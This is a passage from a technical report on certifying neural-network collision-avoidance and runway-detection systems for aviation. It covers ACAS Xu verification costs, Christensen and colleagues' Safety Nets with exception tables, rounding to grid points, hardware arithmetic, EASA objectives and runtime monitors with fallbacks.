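Computing time limits the method. Damour and colleagues fixed both speeds and set the time to 0, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast but approximate verifier, needed about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers needed between 48 and 63 hours for the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. The full input space has about 37 billion boxes, which would take one computer more than 600 years at the same rate.

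Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, use the design as the basis of an argument for a regulator. They treat the table as the specification, so they verify the network by checking that it agrees with the table, and the fallback corrects any disagreement that remains. They based the argument on an unpublished draft of the aviation standard and warn that parts of it may have to change.

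In earlier work, Damour and colleagues note that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough, which is a reason to doubt such an argument. They respond by simulating whole encounters to compare how the network-based and table-based designs behave.

### Copying a network exactly

In a 2024 study of ACAS Xu, Valot and colleagues examined an exact implementation under the draft ED-324. They report that bit-accurate replication took a lot of effort because running the trained model involves so many components.

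One evaluation of the network takes 13,000 multiplications, which a programmer can write as a few loops with a fixed order for every addition. Matching the order of additions that the training framework uses is the hard part.

The specification for ACAS Xu is the table, not the trained network, so the program on the aircraft computer doesn't have to reproduce the network exactly. A developer can compare the program directly with the table. A difference in the last digit of a score matters only if it changes the advisory.

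### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues (2026) use the table in this way for their Safety Nets. They run a network on every point in the table's grid and record each point where it gives the wrong advisory. A second, much smaller table stores the correct advisory for those points. A poor network can still pass, but it needs a larger table of exceptions.

They built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS gives the five turn advisories, and VCAS gives nine vertical ones, such as "do not climb" and "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute".

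The team trained each network on all its grid points and tested it on the same points. The aim was for the network to memorise these points, and the grid contains no others, so the usual concern that a network may memorise its examples and fail on new ones did not apply. The team trained one version of each design to reproduce every score in the table and another to give the best advisory a score of 1 and all others 0. In the smaller networks, the second method cut the typical number of exceptions by a factor of at least ten, and the team used it for all the final networks.

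The team compared three activation functions, 2 to 7 hidden layers, and 25 to 200 units per layer, training each combination five times. ReLU networks with 3 to 5 layers of 50 to 100 units performed best. Training the final networks took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. The error counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
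| Hidden layers in each | 3 of 100 units | 5 of 100 units |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct advisories from the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Wrong advisories (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

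The higher error rate for VCAS is surprising because, in the comparison of designs, the typical VCAS network had 10 to 100 times fewer exceptions, as a share of its grid, than the typical HCAS network. Christensen and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how HCAS represents angles. −180° and 180° are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. The comparison uses medians, whereas the final percentages are averages, so one badly trained network could account for the reversal. If eight VCAS networks made no errors and the ninth got 20 percent of its points wrong, the average error rate would be 2.2 percent.

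### How much memory this saves

The paper compares the totals with the 4 gigabytes needed for the ACAS X table, and reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS have far smaller tables than the real system. A fairer comparison stores the same grid points in different ways:

| Method | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Every score as a 32-bit number | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
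| Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Only the best advisory, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

A plain list of the best advisories is smaller than the Safety Net in both cases and gives the same answers at every grid point. With the list, there would be no network to check for unintended functions.

Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. Storing each advisory in four bits, which is enough to distinguish all nine, would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB.

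A Safety Net could use less memory than a plain list on a finer grid. The paper estimates that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would require about 1.2 billion grid points for each network. A plain list with four bits per point would take 600 megabytes. If the network were wrong on 0.35 percent of points, as in HCAS, and each exception took 13 bytes, the exceptions would take about 55 megabytes. Forty such exception tables would still need 2.2 gigabytes, over four times the memory of the GE computer. The error rate might be lower on a finer grid, because more neighbouring points would share the same advisory, but nobody has shown this for the full system. The paper describes its results as a demonstration of the method, not a size estimate for a certified system.

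### What holds between grid points

Real encounters rarely fall on the grid, so a Safety Net moves each one to the nearest grid point before it checks the exceptions or runs the network. The network therefore receives only grid points as input. Training on grid points alone does not prevent spikes between them, but no encounter can trigger one. This is stronger than a test result because it rules out every unintended function between grid points without a search.

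Rounding to the nearest grid point also changes the advice. The original table-based systems interpolate, calculating scores between entries from the surrounding ones. Suppose that "strong left" scores 10 at a distance of 5,000 feet and 0 at 7,000 feet, that "clear of conflict" scores 8 at both, and that the system gives the advice with the higher score. The advice changes from "strong left" to "clear of conflict" at 5,400 feet with interpolation, but at 6,000 feet with rounding. Between those distances the two systems disagree, although they agree at every grid point.

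The HCAS grid is coarse in places. Its angles are 9° apart, so rounding can change the intruder's direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is a sideways shift of nearly 800 feet. The largest steps in distance are 8,000 feet. Christensen and colleagues describe the rounding as a deliberate departure from the original design and leave a guarantee for the continuous space to future work.

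*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* also rounds the inputs so that a program can check every case, and describes the resulting accuracy as acceptable for ACAS Xu. To find out whether rounding to a particular grid is safe, an engineer would need a closed-loop analysis like Bak and Tran's, with the rounding included.

The grid also has to cover the operating conditions. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The HCAS guarantee of fully correct output therefore applies only to the reduced problem.

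### Whether the check holds on the aircraft computer

The exception table is correct only for the network outputs engineers used to build it. Suppose the two best advisories at a grid point have almost equal scores, and the network chose the right one on the development computer, so the point is not in the table. If the aircraft computer adds the numbers in a different order, the network may choose the other advisory, and nothing will correct it.

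Christensen and colleagues ran their runtime tests on a workstation and report none on avionics hardware. Other safety proofs for control systems have a similar gap between what was checked and the system that will run. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that recent proofs covering unlimited operating time assume the network computes in exact arithmetic and leave out the rounding errors of the real implementation.

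For a Safety Net, engineers can simply repeat the check at every grid point on the aircraft computer and add any new errors to the exceptions. At the speeds measured on the workstation's processor, checking all the points would take about 43 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS. If an aircraft computer took a millisecond per point, it would need 36 minutes for HCAS and 10 hours for VCAS. At that rate, the 1.2 billion points in the full ACAS Xu grid would take 14 days per network.

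Engineers could also make the table less sensitive to the hardware. They could calculate the most that rounding can change a score, then store every grid point where the two best scores differ by less than twice that amount. At the remaining points, the network would make the same choice on any hardware whose rounding error stays within that limit.

The repeated check should include the code around the network. HCAS measures angles in multiples of π/20, which a computer cannot represent exactly. If the aircraft software calculated an angle slightly differently from the development software and searched for an exact match, it could miss a stored exception. Storing each angle as its whole-number position in the grid would avoid this.

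### How the design relates to EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues map Safety Nets to 11 of EASA's objectives. Their most important claim concerns LM-04, which requires a bound on generalisation. They give the gap between known and new data as exactly zero because they have checked every grid point and corrected every error. This is right for the grid, and no statistical bound could be stronger, but it does not extend to encounters between grid points, where the original system might give different advice.

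For both the trained and the implemented model, they also count the check as evidence for testing against requirements, for stability and robustness, and for the completeness of the verification. For the implemented model, the evidence is convincing only if engineers repeat the check on the target. Stability needs further evidence, because matching the table does not show that a small change in an encounter leaves the advice unchanged.

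The list omits IMP-06, under which an applicant shows that implementation has preserved the model's properties. Repeating the check on the target would largely serve the purpose of IMP-06, because it would show that the finished item gives the specified advisory at every grid point.

EASA's Proposed Issue 03 renumbers the objectives and splits LM-04 into a bound the applicant estimates in advance and one the applicant verifies afterwards. The researchers say a Safety Net satisfies only the second of these objectives. The draft also merges the implementation objectives on stability and robustness.

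### A camera that looks for runways

No table of correct answers exists for detecting runways in camera images, because only labelled examples define what counts as a runway. Delseny and colleagues include specifiability, or how completely engineers can write down the intended behaviour, among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning.

Checking every input is also impossible when the inputs are images. An HCAS network has 53,792 grid points, while a grey image of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. Storing exceptions would not help much either, because a stored correction would apply only to an identical image, and the aircraft will almost certainly never record exactly the same image twice.

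*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an alternative for image networks, applying part of the process in the draft aviation standard to an industrial object detector. The team defined the operational design domain for the whole system, derived the conditions for the machine-learning part from it, and designed a data set to match. They then chose a model that met the accuracy, memory and speed requirements. This process gives engineers a documented reason to believe that the examples cover the intended conditions, but it cannot give them the correct answer for an unlabelled image.

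Evidence about implementation carries over from ACAS Xu to the camera much better than evidence about learning. Engineers can still fix the order of operations, review the generated code, and compare the camera's trained and implemented networks on millions of unlabelled images. They can also calculate how large a discrepancy the performance limits allow. These steps don't require a complete specification, because the trained network serves as the reference.

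The count of wrong answers is the evidence that does not carry over from HCAS to the camera. Engineers know that the HCAS networks give about 7,500 wrong advisories and where each one is. For the camera, they can only estimate how often the trained network fails, and they may not discover a rare learned fault.

### Limiting a fault that nobody has found

A runtime monitor checks a network while it operates, and a fallback takes over when the monitor finds a problem. Such measures can count towards approval. In slides from 2023, Pagetti describes certification as the evaluation of an argument about the whole system, including its means of mitigation.

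The simplest monitor checks whether the inputs lie within the operational design domain. MathWorks, an engineering software company, includes one in its simulation of an aircraft that uses the ACAS Xu networks. Checking the ACAS Xu inputs takes a few comparisons, such as whether the distance is below the permitted maximum. A monitor for camera images has to detect conditions such as haze or glare, which can't be identified from any single pixel value. Time of day, altitude and reported visibility can help, but an image can be unusual even when all of them are within range.

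A monitor that checks the output can limit faults of any origin. Suppose that the camera estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centre line, and that satellite navigation gives the same distance to within 10 metres. The monitor accepts the camera's estimate only if the two differ by at most 20 metres. Then

camera error ≤ difference between the two + satellite error ≤ 20 + 10 = 30 metres

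This limit applies to every accepted estimate, whether a fault came from training the camera's network or from a compiler, and it holds even if nobody has found the fault. Accepted estimates can still have errors of less than 30 metres, so the rest of the system has to tolerate them.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If ordinary noise causes a false alarm on one image in 1,000, a system processing ten images a second will raise one every 100 seconds on average. Engineers could remove many of these alarms by requiring three disagreements in a row, but a wrong estimate could then persist for up to 0.3 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers 21 metres.

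The monitor should also fail for different reasons from the network. Suppose the camera gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 10,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous error goes undetected on one approach in 10 million. If the monitor is another network trained on the same images, the same haze may cause both to fail, and the rate of undetected errors could be close to one approach in 10,000.

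ACAS Xu can fall back on the correct advisory from the table. A camera system has no stored correct answer, so its fallback has to be a safe action, such as abandoning the landing or handing control to the pilot. The monitor must raise the alarm while that action is still possible. At 70 metres per second, a pilot who needs five seconds to take over will travel 350 metres, so an alarm 200 metres before touchdown is too late. If the camera is meant to allow landing without satellite navigation, engineers also need another independent source of position, such as radio signals from the airport. Without one, the monitor has nothing to compare the network's output with, and the pilot's view of the runway may be the only check left.
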